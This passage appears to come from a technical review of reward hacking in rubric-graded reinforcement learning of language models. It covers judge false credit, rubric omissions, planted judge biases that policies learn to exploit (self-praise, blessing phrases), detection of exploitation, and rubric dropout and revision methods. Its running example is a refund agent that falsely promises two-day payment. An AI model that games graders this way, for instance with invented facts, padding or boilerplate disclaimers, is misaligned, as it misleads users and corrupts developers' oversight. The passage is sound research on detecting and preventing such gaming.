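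Alternatively, the reply may meet the criterion without helping the customer. Suppose the criterion is that the reply says when the money will arrive, and the agent learns to promise everyone their money within two days, although the bank usually takes five. Even a perfect judge must credit that reply. The fault is an *omission* in the rubric, which doesn't require the date to be true.

Developers can look for false credit by having a stronger judge grade the same replies with the same rubric. Switching to a stronger judge also fixes the problem. To look for omissions, they can use a *rubric-free comparison*, in which the stronger judge decides which of two replies is better without seeing the rubric. Fixing an omission needs a new criterion or a different rule for combining the old ones.

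### Theory from economics and AI

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other, and the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

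In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a system whose reward includes only some of the attributes a person cares about, when all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Under their assumptions, the system keeps taking resources from the omitted attributes until these reach their lowest possible level, and the person can end up worse off than at the start. In a written answer, the limited resource might be the reader's attention, since every extra sentence uses some of it.

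Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, if every randomised policy is possible, a proxy cannot be hacked only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial rewards that treat all policies alike. Almost every rubric is therefore hackable in principle, but experiments are needed to find out whether training will exploit the difference between the rubric and the true reward.

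### A study of both faults

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for false credit and omissions in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers for evaluation only.

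On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

The researchers measured false credit with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

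$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j R_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is newly credited, $R_j$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it, and the sums run over all criteria on all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent has four newly credited criteria across two tasks:

| Task | Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | The reply says when the money will arrive | 0.100 | 3 |
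| Headphones | The reply is courteous | 0.050 | 0 |
| Late parcel | The agent opened the order before paying | 0.075 | 2 |
| Late parcel | The reply states the amount | 0.100 | 0 |

The panel unanimously rejects 0.100 of the 0.325 newly credited weight, so the exploitation rate is 31%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 54%. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the unanimous rule to be conservative.

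| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

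However, a high rate doesn't prove that the policy has exploited anything, because the calculation uses only verdicts that have just changed. Suppose the refund agent stays the same between two checkpoints and meets half of its criteria. The judge credits 95% of the met criteria and 10% of the unmet ones, with new random errors each time. Out of 100 met criteria, the judge newly credits 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, and out of 100 unmet ones, 0.90 × 0.10 × 100 = 9. If the panel rejects all the unmet ones, the exploitation rate is 9/13.75, or 65%. As real improvement slows, the rate will drift towards this noise level, so some of the rise in medicine may reflect slower learning.

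The scores are stronger evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score, which a fourth judge assigned using physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. When the policy was trained with the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 0.316 and stayed near its peak.

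The panel makes mistakes too. On about 3,200 medical verdicts that experts had labelled, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. By this test the strong judge is as accurate as the panel, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. However, the labelled answers came from older models, and the judges may be less accurate on answers from a policy trained to score well with one of them.

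### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and classify all 53,447 cases of unanimously rejected credit. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

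GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly the same proportion of each type. Better-worded criteria could prevent some of them. For example, if the refund rubric had a single criterion, "the reply states the amount and the arrival date", splitting it in two would stop a judge from giving credit for both when the reply states only one.

A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 questions ten times each with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

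$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. They call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs it closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could stop training at that peak.

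In the same experiment, showing the untrained model the medical rubric raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, while training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the model answered without the rubric. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria once it saw them. But the gap between scores with and without the rubric can't reveal what the rubric omits, because an answer written to the rubric serves as the ideal.

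### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the panel saw the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The counts below leave out the prompts on which either comparison ended in a tie:

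| | Without the rubric: untrained preferred | Without the rubric: trained preferred |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric: untrained preferred | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric: trained preferred | 304 | 69 |

On 304 of the 432 prompts, the same three models therefore reversed their preference for the trained policy when the rubric was gone. Their ratings without it, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
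|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges rated completeness higher and overall quality lower. Policies trained with the weak judge lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with about 1 and 0.3 for those trained with the strong judge. Training with the strong judge therefore removed more than half of the loss, but not all of it.

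Factual correctness may have fallen because the policy's answers got longer, rather than because a larger share of its claims were false. The judges are instructed to base this rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. An answer with one error in ten claims would get a 5, and one with three errors in thirty would get a 3, although their error rates are the same. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from answers and found that answers meeting more of the criteria that ask for content contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra mistakes are just as bad for a patient who acts on them, but a developer would fix a problem caused by length differently from a rise in the error rate.

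### Criteria that ask for something to be present

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics give too much weight to what an answer should include and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. Criteria of the second kind are hard to write because an answer can go wrong in many more ways than a rubric can list.

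The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, a gain of 14.9 points. Multiplying by their weight gives an estimated contribution of 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points, almost the entire rise of 13.5 in the total. The same calculation works for each type of criterion:

| What the criterion asks for | Weight (%) | Before (%) | After (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
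| Mention a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 | +0.8 |
| List several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 | +3.2 |
| Make a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 | +6.2 |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 | +2.9 |
| Use a suitable style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 | +0.6 |
| Contain no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 | +0.1 |
| Respect a constraint | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 | −0.3 |
| Other | 1.1 | 19.7 | 24.4 | +0.1 |

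These contributions add up to 13.6, slightly more than the published total, probably because the weights are averages over prompts with different rubrics.

The estimate of 13.4 points is weaker evidence of easy points than it seems, because presence criteria would have supplied about 90% of the gain even if every criterion had improved equally. Nearly half of the gain also came from specific statements that require medical knowledge, such as explaining why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy. Safety disclaimers are better evidence of easy points. They carry 8% of the weight but contributed over a fifth of the gain, and a policy can add the same sentence to every answer.

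Scores on criteria that forbid errors rose slightly, by 2.9 points, although the rubric-free judges rated factual correctness lower. A judge checking the statement "the answer contains no medically incorrect statements" can apparently reach a different conclusion from one told to count mistakes. The breakdown also can't show that presence criteria caused the longer answers, because their share never varied during training.

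### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weakness of the judge the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one deliberately. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers can then watch the clean score and the bonus separately. They used four features: specific words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, they trained Qwen3-4B once for each feature on HealthBench and once on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

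The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never took up blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance. The other six runs differed greatly in how soon the exploitation began:

| Data | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
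| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so early training discouraged it, and the policy took much longer to learn that it raised the reward. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that a policy learns a shortcut sooner when the shortcut tends to accompany good work, which is also when a developer is least likely to be suspicious.

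Exploiting a planted bias left the policy less capable than training without one. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In two other runs, with bonuses for specific words and for blessing phrases, the score rose only to 44.4 and 43.2. A developer who compared only the early and late checkpoints of those two runs would see a modest improvement and miss that the score would have risen further without the bias.

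Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation without access to the clean score. It compares answers from early and late checkpoints, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and estimates when it began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A single self-praising answer may look merely odd, and the change becomes obvious only when the answer is compared with earlier ones.

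CHERRL shows that a biased judge is enough to cause reward hacking, but not how common such biases are. Its bonus of 0.5 for one phrase is probably cruder than any bias in an ordinary judge.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less reliable. At every training step, their method removes a random part of each rubric and calculates the reward from the criteria that remain:

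$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the method keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it. All attempts at a task face the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, which means that the developer keeps every dimension score for a breakdown.

On average, dropout only rescales an attempt's lead over its group, but it also adds noise, and it adds more when the lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two attempts by the refund agent are each 0.20 above their group's average, the first because of one criterion and the second because of four criteria worth 0.05 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the standard deviation of the lead before any rescaling is 0.10 for the first attempt and 0.05 for the second. Training should therefore favour improvement on several criteria over the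 same total improvement on one, although Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition that their experiments don't establish.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to two other sets of questions. HealthBench-Hard tested the medical models, and ResearchQA the science ones. The table gives Claude's scores, with late averages for steps 400 to 600:

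| Model | Test | Best without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

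Without dropout, every model peaked and then declined while GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed high. The 8B science model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and late in training all its answers ran to the length limit. Dropping half the criteria reduced that loss to 16.4 points.

Stopping training early would have worked better than dropout. Without dropout, the 8B science model peaked at 67.5, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford a strong judge for deciding when to stop.

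The medical gains are also too small to trust. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting in the table, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. Its late average was 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 in the single run without dropout, so the apparent gain of 3.0 points disappeared in the second run. The science gains for the 8B model are larger, but each comes from one run.

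Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six published comparisons. In the 4B medical setting, however, the comparison uses each method's second run. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

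The study also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which attempts differ. On HealthBench-Hard its late average was 27.0, below the 28.2 from fixed weights, perhaps because the policy is learning to exploit those same criteria. The version tested left out POW3R's balancing within categories, so this result doesn't directly contradict Tyagi and colleagues' results.

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If no criterion requires the arrival date to be true, the refund agent can promise a refund in two days without losing points, whichever subset of criteria is used.

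### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal between judges with and without the rubric to omissions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

The refund agent shows how the two explanations can both be right. Suppose the shop repairs its omission by adding a criterion, "any date in the reply is correct", worth 0.05. A reply with a false date earns 0.10 for giving a date and nothing for accuracy. A reply with no date earns 0.05, because it fails the old criterion but contains no false date. A correct date earns 0.15, but an agent that hasn't learned to look up the bank's schedule still scores higher by inventing a date than by leaving it out. If a reply had to meet both criteria to earn any of these points, a false date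 would earn nothing. The shop would still need the new criterion, because the old one doesn't check accuracy.

The ProRubric experiments support this mixed account. In the tests on edited answers, grouping the criteria was enough to stop empty mentions from earning points. But recommending a needless test lowered the score only when failure clauses were added, which can cover errors that no criterion forbids. Even with both changes, ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost in medicine.

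The researchers also took the untrained model's answers and added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. This raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points out of 100 in medicine and 10.8 in science. Either some criteria were broad enough to cover the extra material, or the judge was too lenient. False credit grew during training. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half.

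Four training runs would better separate the two explanations. Two would use the original rubric and two an extended one, and each rubric would be scored once as a plain sum and once with grouped criteria. Using the strongest affordable judge in all four would limit the effect of false credit. If the extended rubric helps only when its criteria are grouped, both sides of the dispute are describing the same problem.

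### How far to trust a rubric-free judge

Much of this argument depends on judges who haven't seen the rubric but have criteria of their own. Mahmoud and colleagues named five dimensions in the instructions and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench prompts, where training lengthened answers by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, the drop in overall quality under the same procedure was much smaller, at 0.24 points. The judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie.

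Two judges can also disagree completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna the same pairs of answers, one from the untrained model and one from a policy trained on the weighted sum. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and preferences that depended on the order of the answers:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
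|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. This matches the results from the physicians' consensus criteria and from Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, so several kinds of evidence support the conclusion that training on these rubrics made medical answers worse. In science, a developer using only one of these judges would conclude either that training had helped almost everywhere or that it had done serious harm, depending on the judge.

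A judge that uses no rubric may still share the bias that the policy has learned to exploit. In CHERRL, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, while the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5. But the self-praising policy did worse on IFBench, a test of instruction following, scoring 23.7 against the clean policy's 33.3.

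A judge with a rubric is better for checking whether a reply states the refund amount. A judge without one can notice faults that the rubric leaves out, but its overall preference depends on weights the developers didn't set. The refund agent's developers could ask rubric-free judges to explain each preference and turn recurring reasons into held-out criteria. For example, if several judges cite unrealistic promises, a program can compare each promised date with the day the bank paid the customer.

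## Comparing checkpoints when the rubric changes

The contribution identity requires the same rubric at both checkpoints, but developers often revise a rubric during training. The score can then change because the policy changed or because the rubric did.

One reason to revise a rubric is that its criteria saturate: once nearly every attempt meets a criterion, GRPO has no differences to learn from. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for 100 steps on a fixed list of 21 criteria, and it met roughly 95% of them within about 25 steps. *RARE* (2026) counts how many of a rubric's initial criteria saturate, and the count rises faster later in training.

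Policies also develop faults and merits that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds true but irrelevant chemistry still earns all nine. *DR Tulu* (2025) makes a similar point about research agents, which may find evidence that the rubric's author didn't know about. A policy may also learn to exploit fixed criteria, as the refund agent does when it promises everyone their money within two days.

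### Two policies and two rubrics

Suppose the refund agent's developers notice during training that it hardly ever records why it paid a refund. They add a sixth dimension, record-keeping, with a weight of 0.25, and reduce the other five weights by a quarter. The invented totals are:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| New policy | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A training log that always uses the current rubric shows 0.53 at the start and 0.50 at the end, so the agent seems to have got slightly worse. Let $T(\pi, R)$ be the total of policy $\pi$ on rubric $R$, with a prime marking the new version of each. Then

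$$T(\pi',R') - T(\pi,R) = \underbrace{T(\pi',R) - T(\pi,R)}_{\text{policy: } +0.10} + \underbrace{T(\pi',R') - T(\pi',R)}_{\text{rubric: } -0.13}$$

Changing the rubric first instead gives a rubric effect of 0.42 − 0.53 = −0.11 and a policy gain, measured on the new rubric, of 0.50 − 0.42 = +0.08.

The two logged scores can't separate the effect of the policy change from the effect of the rubric change. A policy gain of 0.30 with a rubric effect of −0.33 would produce the same scores. The developers should grade both policies on both rubrics. One shared rubric is enough to measure a policy gain, but only all four scores show whether that gain depends on the rubric.

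The developers should report both gains, because averaging them would hide a real difference, as it would when the mix of tasks changes. The agent gained 0.10 under the rubric it began training on and 0.08 under the rubric the developers now prefer.

The developers can fill in the table without running new attempts if they kept the early checkpoint's transcripts, action logs and payment records. They should use one fixed judge for all four scores. To test what happens when the policy judges itself, Gandhi and colleagues replayed the judging requests from a training run through successive checkpoints. Of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, checkpoints from the first quarter of training marked 22.1% as met, and those from the last quarter marked 34.9%. A developer who let each checkpoint grade itself would count some of this growing leniency as improvement.

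### Dimensions that exist in only one rubric

A dimension missing from one rubric has a weight of zero there, but the developers can still grade both policies on it. Suppose record-keeping scores 0.09 for the old policy and 0.11 for the new one. The two breakdowns of the policy gain are:

| Dimension | Contribution, old rubric | Contribution, new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +0.007 | +0.005 |
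| Policy compliance | −0.020 | −0.015 |
| Tool use | +0.018 | +0.014 |
| Completeness | +0.060 | +0.045 |
| Format and tone | +0.035 | +0.026 |
| Record-keeping | – | +0.005 |
| **Total** | +0.100 | +0.080 |

The rubric effect has a simple form here. If a new dimension has weight $w$ and score $x$, and the old weights shrink in proportion, the total changes by

$$w\,(x - T)$$

where $T$ is the total on the old rubric. For the old policy this is 0.25 × (0.09 − 0.53) = −0.11, and for the new one 0.25 × (0.11 − 0.63) = −0.13. The revision costs the new policy more even though it keeps slightly better records, because it had a higher total to lose.

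Developers may also drop a nearly saturated dimension, such as format and tone with a score of 0.95. If they remove it from the reward, they should keep grading it as held-out criteria, because the agent may become less courteous once courtesy is no longer rewarded.

A dimension can also keep its name while its criteria change. If completeness gains a third criterion, the developers should compare the two original criteria separately from the new one. They should also treat a reworded criterion as new, because "the reply apologises" and "the reply is courteous" can have very different pass rates.

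Such changes are easy to miss when a language model writes the rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares the rubrics its method produced for the same 100 prompts at different points in training. Between steps 50 and 700, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%, while the share consisting only of a label fell from 20.9% to 9.9%. Scores from steps 50 and 700 therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even on the same prompt.

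### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini compares each pair and writes weighted criteria for differences the existing rubric doesn't cover. After merging duplicates, OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

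In the published algorithm, the list of added criteria starts empty at each step. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses OnlineRubrics as a baseline, instead describes a pool that accumulates. This difference affects how to read a training curve, because an accumulating rubric at least keeps its earlier criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and avoided the attribution problem by testing it on 487 others with fixed, human-written criteria. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model:

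| Training reward | Fixed criteria (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Wins adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, control = untrained model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, control = previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

On the fixed criteria, OnlineRubrics beat training on the human-written rubric by about two points. But training worked almost exactly as well when o3-mini wrote the extra criteria from single answers by the untrained model, which can't reflect anything the model learned later. OnlineRubrics had a clearer lead on AlpacaEval, although adjusting for answer length removes more than half of it.

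These results fill only the old-rubric column of the two-by-two table. The added criteria covered qualities such as practicality and reproducibility, and about 8% of them guarded against gaming the rubric. The researchers could test whether the policy improved on the added criteria by saving those from one late step and grading the untrained and trained models on them.

### DRACO

Gandhi and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and IBM Research, change the rubric even more. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. AppWorld's tests check whether the agent completed each task, but the researchers used them only for evaluation.

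At each step, the agent makes six attempts at a task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the task's instructions, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. The method then drops every criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$, its reward is

$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

DRACO also changes how GRPO uses the reward. The judge names the steps responsible for each verdict, and a step's quality $Q$ is the share of passes among the verdicts attributed to it. Steps with a higher $Q$ receive more of the credit when an attempt beats its group's average, and steps with a lower $Q$ receive more of the blame when an attempt falls below it.

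Suppose an above-average attempt by the refund agent has an advantage of 1 and three steps of equal length. Opening the order and sending the reply each have a quality of 1. The payment has a quality of 0.5, because the amount was right but the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. Standard GRPO gives every step an advantage of 1. DRACO gives the payment 0.6 and the other two steps 1.2 each. The total is still 3, but DRACO reinforces the unchecked payment half as much as each of the other steps.

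The researchers compared runs with and without each part of the method. The pass rates below are averages over training, each on that run's own rubric, and the last column gives success on 168 new tasks:

| Training reward | Criteria passed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 69.4 |
| Fixed rubric | about 95 | 81.1 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | about 95 | 81.9 |
| Changing rubrics | 66.9 | 82.1 |
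| Changing rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 74.2 | 85.3 |

The DRACO agent completed more tasks than the agents trained on the fixed rubric, even though its rubric score was lower. When Gandhi and colleagues regraded its attempts on the fixed rubric, which wasn't used to train it, the pass rate was 91.3%. Most of the gap between 74% and 95% therefore came from DRACO's harder criteria. They didn't grade the other agents on those criteria, so one cell of the table is empty.

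Keeping only the criteria that at least one attempt failed also hides progress. Suppose an agent meets each proposed criterion 80% of the time, independently across six attempts. Its pass rate on the kept criteria is 73%. If the agent improves to 95% and the criteria are selected again from its new attempts, that rate rises only to 81%. It can't exceed five out of six, or 83%, because at least one of the six attempts failed each kept criterion.

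A breakdown by dimension would also be difficult. Of the 6,245 distinct criteria the judge scored, 84.4% applied to only one task each. One, for example, checked that the agent used only the owner's playlists. Developers would have to assign each criterion to a lasting dimension when the judge writes it, then grade both checkpoints on a saved set.

Changing the rubrics without step credit added 1.0 point to task success, and adding step credit to the fixed rubric added 0.8. Together they added 4.2 points. Step credit can distinguish between steps only if an attempt passes some criteria and fails others. By the last quarter of training on the fixed rubric, it couldn't do this in 91.9% of attempts, compared with 56.5% for DRACO. On a harder set of 417 tasks, however, DRACO beat the plain fixed rubric by only 1.0 point, and the researchers didn't repeat the training runs to measure how much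 results vary.

### MetaRubric

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric between stages of training instead of at every step. Fan and Yoon are mainly concerned about false credit. When they deleted the required content from answers, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before.

After each stage, MetaRubric changes the weights and then the wording. It groups criteria by importance and by how they depend on the facts in the prompt. The weight of a criterion in group $g$ is

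$$w = \omega\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

where $\omega$ is the base weight for its level of importance, $L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. Moving weight towards failures lowers the total of an unchanged policy, so progress can again look like decline.

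A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts a change only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. In one run, MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria at least once.

To find out whether the final rubric explained the gains, Fan and Yoon trained a new model on it from the start. The table gives results for the Qwen3-4B family on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset and on a test about dental X-rays:

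| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric, initial rubric throughout | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Training with the final rubric alone recovered 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on the first test and 20.7% on the second. This was no better than training with the initial rubric, so the benefit seems to have come from the sequence of revisions. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements emphasised late in training provide a different signal to an untrained model. One possible reason is that a model can't learn from extra weight on a criterion it still fails every time.

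Each result comes from one seed, so the differences of less than a point are probably not meaningful. Gains of this size are also possible without revising the rubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training procedure, reached 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard without such revisions.

The retraining result shows that measuring a change in the policy is separate from attributing that change to a cause. Grading two checkpoints on the final rubric can correctly measure how much the policy changed by that standard, even if training on that rubric from the start would not have produced the same change.

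*RARE* tests a single revision more directly. It trains two copies of a scriptwriting model from the same checkpoint, one on the original rubric and one on the revised rubric, with the same data in the same order. GPT-5.4 grades both on fixed measures that don't depend on either rubric. Across three styles of script, the copy trained on the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. The refund agent's developers could run the same test for record-keeping, repeating both training runs with several seeds.

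### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by looking for faults in the rubric before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with repeated attacks and repairs:

1. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch it.
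4. The method keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

For the refund agent, an attack might be the false two-day promise, and the repaired rubric would require the promised date to be true. RubricArmor runs at most seven rounds. The rubric then stays fixed throughout training, so the contribution identity applies without regrading.

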